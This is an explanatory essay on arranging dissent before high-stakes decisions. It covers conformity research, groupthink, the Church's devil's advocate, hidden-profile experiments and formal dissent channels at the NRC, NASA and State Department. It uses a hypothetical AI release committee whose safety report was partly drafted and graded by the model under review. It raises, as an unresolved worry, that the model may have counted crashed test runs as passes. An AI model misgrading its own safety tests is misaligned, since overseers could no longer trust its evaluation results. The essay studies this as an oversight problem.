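# Adversarial dissent before high-stakes decisions, and whether AI models can serve as independent critics

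## Why groups arrange for disagreement before a decision

Adversarial dissent is the practice of having someone argue against a proposal before a group commits to it. The Catholic Church made it part of the process for declaring saints, and armies, intelligence agencies and company boards use versions of it today. A critic here means any person, team or AI model that a group asks to find flaws in a proposal before deciding on it.

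Suppose a nine-member committee at an AI company has to decide whether to release a new model to the public. A safety report concludes that the model gives no serious help to anyone planning a cyberattack and that the remaining risks are low enough for release. The staff who wrote the report used the model itself to write some of the test code, sort thousands of test transcripts into passes and failures, and draft several chapters. Most of the committee find the report convincing, but one member, an engineer, remembers that a batch of test runs crashed early and is not sure whether the model counted those runs as passes. The chair, who would like to release the model this week, asks whether anyone objects.

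If nobody speaks, the minutes will show nine people in agreement. How much that agreement is worth depends on how they came to it.

### How a group comes to agree on a mistake

People go along with what they hear others say, even when it contradicts what they see. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch placed one unwitting student among several actors and asked each person in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On some rounds every actor gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 210 people from the campus of the University of Bern. Each real subject answered fifth in a group of six, after four actors. Subjects erred on 33 per cent of the rounds in which the actors answered wrongly, close to Asch's 36.8 per cent, but almost nobody erred when the actors answered correctly. Paying subjects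 one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced the error rate to 25 per cent. The actors also influenced subjects' opinions. When the actors said yes to more power for trade unions, 72 per cent of subjects agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the actors said no.

These participants were students among strangers, with very little at stake. The evidence is mixed on whether professionals deciding something important would be more independent. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment, with 90 participants, in which paying people for accuracy halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a hard one. The sample was small, but judging whether an AI model is safe is also hard, and people who badly want to get it right have a reason to look at what their colleagues think.

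Deference of that sort can be rational rather than cowardly. Suppose each of the nine has studied the evidence alone, and each one's own reading is right 70 per cent of the time. They then give their views in turn. If the first two say "release", the third should say "release" too, even if his own reading says "hold", because two readings outweigh one. The fourth knows that the third would have said "release" either way, so he learns nothing from the third's view and should also follow the first two. The same is true of everyone after him, so the last seven views add no information. On these assumptions, a secret ballot would give the wrong majority about 10 per cent of the time, and speaking in turn would do so about 16 per cent of the time (if a member who finds the arguments evenly balanced follows his or her own reading). With twenty-five members, the ballot's error rate falls below 2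 per cent, while the rate for speaking in turn stays near 16 per cent.

Who speaks first matters even more when that person is in charge. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, the Stanford psychologist Philip Zimbardo argues that the key to bad group decisions is whether the leader makes a position clear before the group deliberates.

A committee can also fail because the decisive fact never comes up, even if no member defers to another. If each member who knows a fact has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all nine know will come up 87 per cent of the time, while the crashed test runs that only the engineer knows about will come up 20 per cent of the time. Discussion therefore mostly covers what everyone already knew. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management told Yale Alumni Magazine that in corporate disasters such as Enron the relevant knowledge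 was always "within arm's reach", because employees had it and had tried to make themselves heard. People also mistake silence for consent. American army officers call this "the bus to Abilene", after a story about a Texan family who drive to Abilene on a hot day and discover on arrival that none of them had wanted to go.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has spent much of her career studying dissent, told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one person who challenges it, even wrongly, frees the others to say what they think. She added that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90 per cent of the time. The jury figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the first majority will often be right. The finding about a lone challenger is more useful, because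 a chair can arrange for one. Psychologists have tested at some length whether a challenger still helps when only playing a part.

### Groupthink and Kennedy's two Cuban decisions

The best-known account of why groups make bad decisions came from Irving Janis, a Yale psychologist who wondered how such clever men had approved the American invasion of Cuba in 1961. In *Groupthink*, Janis gave that name to a way of thinking in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He distinguished this from fear of punishment. He argued that members who feel accepted by a group are less afraid to speak, but they also take on its loyalties and come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. If he was right, asking a loyal committee for objections would fail even where nobody was afraid, because the members would have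 none.

His main case was the Bay of Pigs, where a CIA-organised brigade of Cuban exiles landed in April 1961 to overthrow Fidel Castro and was defeated within days. President Kennedy's advisers had not questioned three assumptions: that obsolete bombers could knock out Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that his army was too weak to dislodge a small brigade from a beachhead, and that he could not put down uprisings in support of the brigade.

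Kennedy knew of some of the objections to the plan, but they changed nothing, in part because nobody had to answer them properly. Arthur Schlesinger, one of the advisers, set out his objections in a memorandum to Kennedy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk, then kept nearly silent in the meetings. When others voiced a tentative doubt, Kennedy let the CIA's men refute it immediately and did not ask who else shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked every member except Schlesinger to vote. Senator William Fulbright was invited to express his misgivings, but when he had finished, Kennedy moved to the next item. Rusk never told the group that three officials outside it had strong objections. At a birthday party, the President's brother Robert told Schlesinger privately, "Don't push it any further." Janis called people who shield a leader from unwelcome information in this way "mindguards."

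Eighteen months later many of the same men advised Kennedy on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Janis thought they did it well. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would talk freely, had subgroups draw up rival plans and criticise each other's, and relied on his brother and his aide Theodore Sorensen to attack weak arguments from any side. The contrast appealed to Janis because almost the same people had followed a different procedure. However, the historian Qureshi (2026) argues in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the second group also worked from a false premise. It believed the missiles were part of a plan against West Berlin, when the Soviet Union was responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. Dissent was not safe either, since the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the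 United Nations, as an appeaser for favouring a peaceful settlement without a naval blockade.

Papers and memoirs that appeared after Janis wrote suggest that Kennedy judged the Bay of Pigs invasion largely by how much it could hurt him politically, and better discussion among his advisers might not have changed that. Groupthink has also held up poorly as a general theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, none of which confirmed the full chain of causes. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes a later experiment in which two of 23 predictions came out as Janis expected and seven were significantly in the opposite direction. The older findings on conformity do not depend on groupthink theory.

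Janis's remedies, which he called hypothetical, have lasted despite doubts about his theory. He wanted leaders to keep their preferences to themselves, competing teams to study the same problem, and groups to give high priority to airing doubts. He also wanted members to share the role of devil's advocate, a critic who argues against a proposal whatever he or she believes. Sonnenfeld thinks sharing the role is essential because colleagues soon learn to discount a person who always objects, though the Catholic Church gave the role to one official at a time for more than three centuries.

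### The Church's devil's advocate

From the thirteenth century, the Catholic Church examined candidates for sainthood by a method it called the *contradictorium*, in which two parties argue opposite sides before an impartial judge, according to *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification* (Gray, 2015). Pope Sixtus V founded a department to handle these cases in 1588, and in 1631 Urban VIII named Antonio Cerri the first permanent Promoter of the Faith, the officer people came to call the devil's advocate. His duty, according to Catholic Online's *Advocatus Diaboli*, was to prepare in writing "all possible arguments, even at times seemingly slight" against the candidate.

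He did not have to believe these arguments, but the candidate's side had to reply to them, and the file contained both the objections and the replies. The cardinals and advisers who weighed them had argued for neither side, and the pope then decided. Schlesinger's memorandum went to the President without a required reply, a file containing both sides, or a review by people who had argued for neither.

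The procedure was also slow. Bishops asked for something simpler, and historians wanted the Church to rely more on documents and less on trial procedure. John Paul II rewrote the rules in 1983 in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*. The Promoter kept his title, but he now chairs the meeting of theologians, votes in it and writes the report on it. Under the new rules, he has no explicit duty to oppose anybody. According to Gray, the rest of his old role went to other officials. An undersecretary checks whether the local inquiry followed the law. Another official, the relator, prepares the case file with a collaborator proposed by the candidate's side, and both sign a single document, which replaces the old objections and replies.

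Alberto Royo Mejía, the Promoter in 2024, defended the change in Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day ‘devil’s advocate’ in the process of canonization* (2024). He said that cases used to get stuck because one man had to study them all, and that the idea behind the office is still the same. He may well look for a candidate's faults as hard as any of his predecessors did, but the law does not oblige his successor to do so. Gray would like to see more of the old method and suggests, for instance, giving the officials who check an inquiry's validity the specific task of raising objections to it.

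The release committee is in much the same position as the cardinals have been since 1983. It has one document, which all its authors agree on, and nobody has written the case against release.

### Language models and what they have in common

The chair could ask one of the nine to write that case. She could also give the report to a second AI model and ask it for objections, which would take a few minutes and very little money. The value of its objections would depend on how such models are made.

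A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces code, answers to questions and objections to safety reports in this way. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set in stages.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The program works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and predicts the next token at each point. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. An algorithm then adjusts all the program's numbers slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many times. A model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of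 reasoning this way because they all help with prediction. It also learns mistakes, because a model that predicts a false claim receives a low penalty when thousands of web pages repeat that claim.

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also have it produce answers, score them, and adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as running code to see whether it works. How readily a model finds fault with a document or agrees with the person asking depends a good deal on what earned high scores at this stage.

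Models from one developer that share architecture, data or training methods form a model family. A committee would worry about using a critic from the same family as the model under review, and its chair might choose one from another company, though models from different companies also overlap. Companies collect text from the same public web, including the same encyclopaedia articles, scientific papers and code. Most build on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and they read and copy each other's published training methods. Some train models on the output of a competitor's model, and text generated with one company's model ends up on web pages that another company later collects. Developers publish little about their training data, so the chair can't easily find out how much two models share.

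Suppose she asks the second model anyway, and it answers that the report is sound. That may be true. But her request may be of a kind that seldom brings out objections, as the chair's own question to the room may have been. Or the second model may make the same mistake as the first, in which case its approval gives her almost no new information. The same doubts apply to a human reviewer, and they come down to two questions: which procedures produce dissent that helps the people deciding, and when a critic's agreement counts as separate evidence that the proposal is right.

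## Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

The chair of the release committee has several ways to get the case against release argued. She could order a colleague to argue it, ask for a rival plan, assign people to attack the model, or make it easier for a member who already has doubts to voice them. Researchers have compared such procedures since 1969, and most think some conflict is better than none. They disagree about how much conflict helps when the chair has ordered it.

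### Four ways to argue against release

Authentic dissent is disagreement voiced by someone who holds the opposing view. If the engineer says that he distrusts the pass rate because some test runs crashed, and that he would hold the model back, he is an authentic dissenter. Nobody appointed him, and he may be wrong. The committee learns that some runs crashed and that someone who remembers the tests finds this worrying.

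A devil's advocate does not need to have doubts about the decision. The chair picks a member, possibly one who is keen to release the model, and tells her to argue against the release as well as she can. She would look for weak assumptions in the report, for instance that every run the model counted as a pass had actually finished, but she would not have to say what the company should do instead.

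Dialectical inquiry, unlike devil's advocacy, requires someone to propose an alternative plan. The management researcher Richard Cosier called this the fundamental difference between the two procedures, though he suspected that groups could get the same benefit without such a plan. Some members would write a complete counter-proposal, such as releasing the model only to a few hundred vetted customers. They would base it on the assumption, contrary to the report, that the tests missed serious abuses and that attackers will be more inventive than the testers were. The committee would then hear the two plans debated. This is more work, but it could help a committee that thinks its only options are to release the model this week or not at all.

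A red team plays the opponent and tries to make a plan or system fail. Here, a few security specialists would spend two weeks acting like criminals and trying to get working attack code out of the model. They might produce a transcript in which the model supplies it, which nobody could get by arguing over the existing report. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*, Charlan Nemeth treats red teaming as another kind of role-play that tends to lack authenticity. That seems a smaller problem for a red team than for a debater, because a working attack is convincing even if the person who found it expected to fail.

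### Ordered conflict against ordinary discussion

In 1986 the management researchers Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy by devil's advocacy, by dialectical inquiry, or by talking until they reached a consensus. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again and to accept their group's decision.

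Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason by comparing each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. Groups that used either conflict procedure did significantly better than that average. Consensus groups did not, so it is not clear that meeting added anything for them. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-advancing middle managers who did strategic planning, and the conflict procedures again did better.

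It is much less clear which of the two procedures is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave a planning task to 25 groups. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer over their plans. The researchers also sorted people by cognitive complexity, roughly the habit of seeing a problem from many sides. Devil's advocacy groups made up of people low on this measure wrote worse recommendations than the other groups, and a few of their members did more of the talking. But with 25 groups split four ways, there were only about six of each kind, so a couple of unusual groups could have produced any of these differences.

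Reviews of the whole literature are more favorable to both procedures. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk summarized two decades of research as showing that both work better than expert-based approaches that involve no conflict. Later researchers cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory results for the conclusion that both improve the quality of group decisions. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, drew a random sample from a much wider literature and rated the evidence for devil's advocacy as moderate to strong.

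Fjermestad (2019) reviewed 52 studies in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*. Devil's advocacy did better in experiments, where the groups were mostly students, while dialectical inquiry looked good in case and field studies, where the groups were practising managers with someone in charge. Perhaps managers get more out of a counter-proposal because they know the business well enough to write a good one. Or perhaps a company willing to pay for two full plans also takes its decisions seriously in other ways. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using a field study without a comparison group.

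All these studies compare assigned conflict with no conflict, or one assigned procedure with another. None compares an appointed critic with a sincere dissenter, which is the comparison a chair needs when someone in the room already has real doubts.

### The same words from two kinds of critic

Nemeth doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she tested them. Testing them is difficult because sincere dissenters may simply argue better than assigned ones. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people who had to argue a view they did not hold struggled and raised superficial objections, and it proposes using AI models instead. To find out whether sincerity itself matters, Nemeth had to keep the wording the same for sincere and assigned dissenters.

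In her first experiment, which Spirituality & Health describes, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight bands of compensation for pain and suffering, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone privately favoured less than $150,000. The messages each person read, supposedly from the other three, came from a script. Two of the supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or made the same arguments after the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate.

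Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, not counting paraphrases of what they had read, and their thoughts covered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the low award they had started with, a response psychologists call bolstering.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the advocate failed because nobody knew what she really believed. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view the group did not know, one known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one known to believe it. The participants then proposed as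 many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate had similar effects, even though the only difference between the one who believed her case and the sincere dissenter was that she had been asked to argue it.

Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone who is playing a part, in particular because they can't hope to change that person's mind, whereas a sincere dissenter who persists makes them consider that they may be wrong. *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990) provides some independent support for the importance of persistence. In one experiment, 66 female undergraduates in groups of four listened to lists of words and were asked which category of word they had noticed first. Some then learned that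 one person in the group had noticed a different category from everyone else. Participants who heard this after each of three lists later recalled 60 per cent of the words, compared with 48 per cent for those who heard nothing about the others. Hearing it only once made no significant difference. In a second experiment, a minority that changed its answer from list to list did not improve recall either. Remembering word lists is very different from making a release decision, but an advocate who makes one speech and then goes back to agreeing with everybody resembles the minority that did not improve recall.

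### When the decisive fact is in one person's head

Neither the injury case nor the management problem had a correct answer, so the two experiments can't show whether sincere dissent makes a group more likely to be right. Psychologists test that with a task called a hidden profile. They divide the facts among the members so that the facts everyone knows point to a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member knows separately. The release committee faces this kind of problem if the engineer's crashed runs change the answer.

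*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The full file contained ten facts about each candidate. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six facts per candidate, chosen so that the best one appeared to have three good and three bad points while each rival had four good and two bad. After reading, the students wrote down their preferences, and the experimenters used these to form groups that agreed or disagreed, so the disagreement was sincere.

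The analysis covered 135 groups of three. When all three members had the full file, every group chose the best candidate. When the facts were split among the members and all three began by preferring the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups chose the best one (7 per cent). With the facts still split, that rose to 12 of 46 groups (26 per cent) when members disagreed but nobody favoured the best candidate, and to 26 of 42 (62 per cent) when one member did. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

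Disagreement seems to have worked mainly by making people talk more. Groups with dissent discussed the candidates for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent in groups without it. Members of one group that began in agreement only told each other whom they preferred and mentioned no facts. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies in which the amount of privately held information that a group pooled correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, which is large for this kind of research.

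The most surprising finding here, that groups gain from dissent even when the dissenter is wrong, is also the shakiest. Only 2 of 28 groups without dissent got the right answer, compared with 12 of 46 groups in which members disagreed but none favoured the right answer at first. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report a p-value of 0.044, meaning that if dissent had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 4 times in 100. An exact test on the same counts gives about 0.065, and the data are consistent with a true gain of roughly 3 to 35 percentage points. An earlier experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no gain, with 12 per cent of groups with two camps getting the right answer, against 24 per cent of groups that agreed. The advantage of having a member who already favours the right answer is much larger and easier to believe, but less surprising, since that member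 will bring the answer up.

An assigned critic can help with hidden profiles too. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave groups a mystery to solve, divided the clues among the members, and told one member of some groups to act as devil's advocate. Roberto (2012) describes this role as questioning assumptions and encouraging the others to think differently. The groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the mystery freely. They also had more personal friction, which Waddell and colleagues warn could make a decision harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive argument, and they expect a smaller benefit where the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong answer.

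### Whether an assigned critic can entrench a mistake

Nemeth thinks a devil's advocate may do the opposite of what the chair wants. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) hold in *Better Than Individuals?* that dissent should be authentic if it is to widen people's thinking. A stronger argument against assigned critics is that when people know a critic is playing a part, they give the criticism less weight, think up replies, and finish with more reasons for their original view than they started with. If that view is mistaken, the group will be harder to correct than if it had heard no criticism. An appointed critic can therefore entrench an error, even though the minutes will show that the committee considered the other side.

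The evidence that people discount an assigned critic is fairly good, since the two 2001 experiments held the words constant. Some of that discounting is reasonable. Suppose the chair thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that release is safe, and the engineer's judgement on such questions is right 70 per cent of the time. If he sincerely says "hold", her estimate should fall to about 39 per cent before she hears his reasons. If she had ordered him to say "hold", he would have said it whatever he thought, and her estimate should stay at 60 per cent. But a committee that also discounts his reasons is making a mistake, because a crashed test run is equally bad for the report whether the person who mentions it believes the objection or was assigned to make it.

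The evidence for bolstering is weaker. Nemeth reports that people listed more thoughts on their own side after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing a sincere dissenter. Showing that an advocate does harm would require a comparison with having no critic. Some of the extra confidence may also be reasonable. If a colleague spends a week looking for the strongest objections to a plan and finds only feeble ones, it is sensible to think better of the plan.

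By contrast, studies of what groups choose to read suggest that an assigned critic can help. Groups that lean towards an option tend to ask for information that supports it. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report, from work with groups of two to seven people, that an assigned advocate reduces this bias, though by less than real disagreement does. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public bodies in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others were split, and some used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement again did more than the advocate to prevent one-sided reading, and much of the difference had to do with how confident the groups were. Sincere dissent worked better than assigned dissent in both lines of research, but Nemeth's first experiment is the only one in which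 the assigned critic seems to push people towards their own side.

The last step, from more supporting thoughts to a worse decision, has the least evidence. Groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups without one in the mystery experiment, which had a right answer, and better than groups that sought consensus in the strategy experiments. If devil's advocates regularly entrenched mistakes, these groups should have done worse.

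One result gives the sceptics some support. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep backing a losing course of action or to put more into it. They asked people individually how they would divide money between two alternatives, then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate, but not in unanimous groups with an advocate. This is a real limitation, because unanimous groups most need a critic. But an advocate who fails to reduce escalation has not necessarily made it worse, and pulling out of a losing investment is not always the right choice.

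Most of the participants in this research were students, with little at stake and no boss present. The 2002 experiment and one of the strategy studies used working managers and got similar results, which is some evidence that the findings extend beyond students. Neither reproduced a meeting in which the person in charge wants a particular answer. Analysts in the American intelligence agencies use devil's advocacy on real problems, but Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that such techniques had received little systematic evaluation there. High stakes could make an appointed critic more effective, because colleagues have good reason to listen, or less effective, because she may worry about her career.

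Psychologists do not seem to have repeated the 2001 experiments on a large scale since 2020, and recent work has addressed other questions. In *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026) treat it as established that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, but note that little is known about who takes on the role and when. They developed a 26-item questionnaire to measure people's inclination to dissent, using four studies with 1,481 participants. The 2025 paper *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* examines a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was in the wrong in a quarrel. Users valued agreement more when there was hardly any consensus and dissent more when there was a moderate one. As the consensus grew stronger, they tended towards no preference. If committees behave similarly, the engineer's objection will be more welcome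 early in the discussion than after six colleagues have said they are convinced.

On balance, the evidence supports ranking sincere dissent first, an assigned critic second and ordinary discussion last. A chair whose group has no doubters should still appoint a member to object. The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a different reason for doing so in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*. Some judgements, such as that a person is a saint or a wrongdoer, lead to actions that a group should take only on grounds it understands and can fully stand behind. On her view, a group can't get such grounds from a device that spares it from thinking, and a devil's advocate protects the group's thinking by taking part in it.

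### A sincere dissenter in the official role

In the second 2001 experiment, the advocate who was known to believe her case did no better than the one known to disagree with it, so an official request to argue a case seems to be enough to turn sincere dissent into role-playing. This suggests that a chair who knows the engineer has doubts would be making a mistake by appointing him devil's advocate, even though he believes the case, knows the facts, and would have the title to protect him from anyone who resented his objections.

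The escalation experiment, in which real disagreement and an assigned role worked together, is compatible with Nemeth's result, although it appears to point the other way. In Nemeth's experiment, the group heard dissent only from the person assigned to give it. In the groups that Greitemeyer and colleagues studied, members had stated their preferences before anyone received a role, so their disagreement did not depend on the role. The outcomes also differed, since Nemeth's experiment measured the number of ideas and the escalation experiment measured persistence with a losing investment.

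If that reading is right, the order of events matters. The chair could ask all nine members for written views before the meeting, which would put the engineer's doubts on paper under his own name. She could then appoint someone else as devil's advocate, who could work from his memo. This arrangement would keep his sincerity visible and still guarantee that someone argues the case to the end, but none of these experiments tested it.

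The appointed advocate should also have more than an afternoon to work on the critique. Nemeth told Schlitz about an exercise in which people spend several days writing out why their own decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She called it "like a clone of authentic dissent" and about as close as one can get without a real dissenter. This concession from the leading critic of role-play suggests that part of the problem with devil's advocates is that most of them do little work.

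After the 1983 reform removed the devil's advocate's duty to oppose, the Catholic Church invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens to argue against Mother Teresa. He was clearly sincere, having already called her a fraud. One of his complaints was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism, which the Church decided was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he improved the scrutiny anyway, which is possible but hard to check. The case also shows that sincere critics may object on grounds the decision-makers do not accept. A devil's advocate from inside the Church would have known that seeking converts would not count against a candidate for sainthood.

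## Rules that require dissent in committees and boards

So far the chair has wanted to hear objections. Plenty of chairs do not, so governments and companies sometimes write dissent into their rules. How much such a rule achieves depends on seven choices:

- who appoints the critic, or whether anyone with doubts may come forward
- what evidence the critic may see
- whether the critic enters before or after the decision
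- whether the person deciding must answer in writing
- whether an objection can delay or block the decision
- where the critic can appeal
- what protects the critic afterwards

A company could settle only the first of these. For instance, it could give the engineer a right to file a memo about the crashed test runs but let the chair ignore it.

### Who objects, and with what evidence

In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Two years later the U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies red-team their own conclusions "as appropriate". That phrase leaves a lot of room to decide which conclusions to red-team.

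The Act also creates a reviewer of finished intelligence reports, who may oversee analysis in general but may not help write any particular report. The reviewer checks whether analysts used all available sources, expressed uncertainty properly and included alternative analyses where appropriate. These checks require access to the underlying intelligence, so the reviewer can find missing evidence as well as weak reasoning. But policymakers may already have acted on a report by the time it is reviewed, and neither provision requires anyone to answer the criticism.

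NASA relies on people to volunteer dissent, and it learned from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia that they can do little without evidence. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage, but managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. The accident investigation board found that managers had in effect expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, which was very hard to do without the photographs.

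NASA appointed "technical authorities" on the board's recommendation, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*. These are specialists in engineering, safety or health who oversee projects independently. Their funding does not come from those projects (National Academies, *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes*, 2018), so a project manager who dislikes their questions can't cut their budget. They also guide what NASA (2023) calls formal dissent. Someone who thinks a decision is against NASA's interests, and important enough for higher management to review, can appeal it level by level as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency.

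The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, also waits for someone to come forward, but a panel then gathers the evidence. Under the *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023), an employee or contractor files a form explaining the disagreement and may nominate people for the panel, which normally has three members, including one of the nominees. The chair is a senior official, normally from another office, and can't be the employee's boss or the boss's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped to form the disputed position. It can examine records, interview staff and consult outside experts, and it should ignore the employee's qualifications and motives. A panel like this could help the engineer, who only remembers that some runs crashed and may have no access to the logs.

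### Before or after the decision

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagree with a draft can use the non-concurrence process. Once the agency has adopted a position, they have to file a differing professional opinion instead.

The State Department makes a similar division. If two offices can't agree on a proposal, the department's rules require the office in charge to give the other's dissenting memorandum to the superior who will decide. The Dissent Channel, by contrast, lets individual diplomats send the Secretary of State their objections to a policy, including one already in force.

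Objections are easier to act on before anyone has announced the decision or built anything on it, though later objections can draw on what has happened since. A release committee mainly needs early objections, because it can withdraw a model a month after release but can't undo what attackers did with it in the meantime.

### Who has to answer

The Dissent Channel grew out of a protest. In April 1970 about 250 State Department employees signed a statement against the bombing of Cambodia, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*. President Nixon wanted to fire them, but the department resisted and they kept their jobs.

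The State Department's first instructions for dissenters, issued in November 1971, did not require anyone to act on dissenters' messages. The American Foreign Service Association's *The State Department Dissent Channel* recounts that the chair of the Open Forum, a staff group, objected to this. In April 1972 the department made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for handling each message. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*, that staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 to send a substantive reply.

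The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent*, which compares dissent channels at several agencies, distinguishes mechanisms that report dissent from mechanisms that resolve it. The first kind makes sure leaders know about a disagreement. The second, found mostly where disputes are technical, leads to an investigation and a conclusion. The Dissent Channel is in between, since the dissenter gets an answer but nobody has to establish who is right.

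The NRC's 2023 procedure belongs to the second kind. Before investigating, the panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it, which makes it harder for the panel to answer an easier question than the one the employee raised. The panel then reports its conclusions, and a senior manager issues a written decision with reasons. The weak point is that this manager normally runs the office that produced the disputed document and is not bound by the panel's report.

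There is little evidence that these dissent channels change decisions. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service concluded from the few public messages that dissent may rarely affect foreign policy. In 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and 20 of his staff protested American silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon kept his policy and had Blood recalled. The Project On Government Oversight also found few public successes. But the State Department does not publish the messages, and people have more reason to leak a dissent that failed than one that worked. The public record therefore probably makes the channel look less useful than it is, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

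### Delay and the right to appeal

The most common practical objection to dissent rules is that they slow decisions down. The NRC allowed itself 135 business days, more than six months, to decide a differing professional opinion. It sometimes missed that deadline, and an appeal could take another 77 business days. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, complained in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant".

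Congress had already told the agency to make the delay proportionate to the stakes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) also devoted part of a workshop on the NRC's culture, attended by former commissioners and staff, to improving the agency's dissent procedures. In March 2026 the NRC cut its target to between 11 and 21 business days. Staff now screen each dispute for significance and check whether the agency has dealt with it before, and those who work on it set aside their other duties. Two trials on draft decisions took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 before. The trials show that the process can be fast, but two cases are too few to show whether it still catches mistakes.

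Some of the old delay did little harm, because differing professional opinions concern positions the agency has already adopted, and a slow review mostly postpones a possible correction. Non-concurrence can hold up a decision still in draft, but the NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and King estimated that about ten or fewer enter either process.

Screening has its own drawback, because people often disagree about how significant a problem is. In the plan the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to Congress in 2025, staff rate each issue low, medium or high, and close low-rated ones with no further action. The crashed test runs might well get a low rating, since nobody knows how many there were until someone checks.

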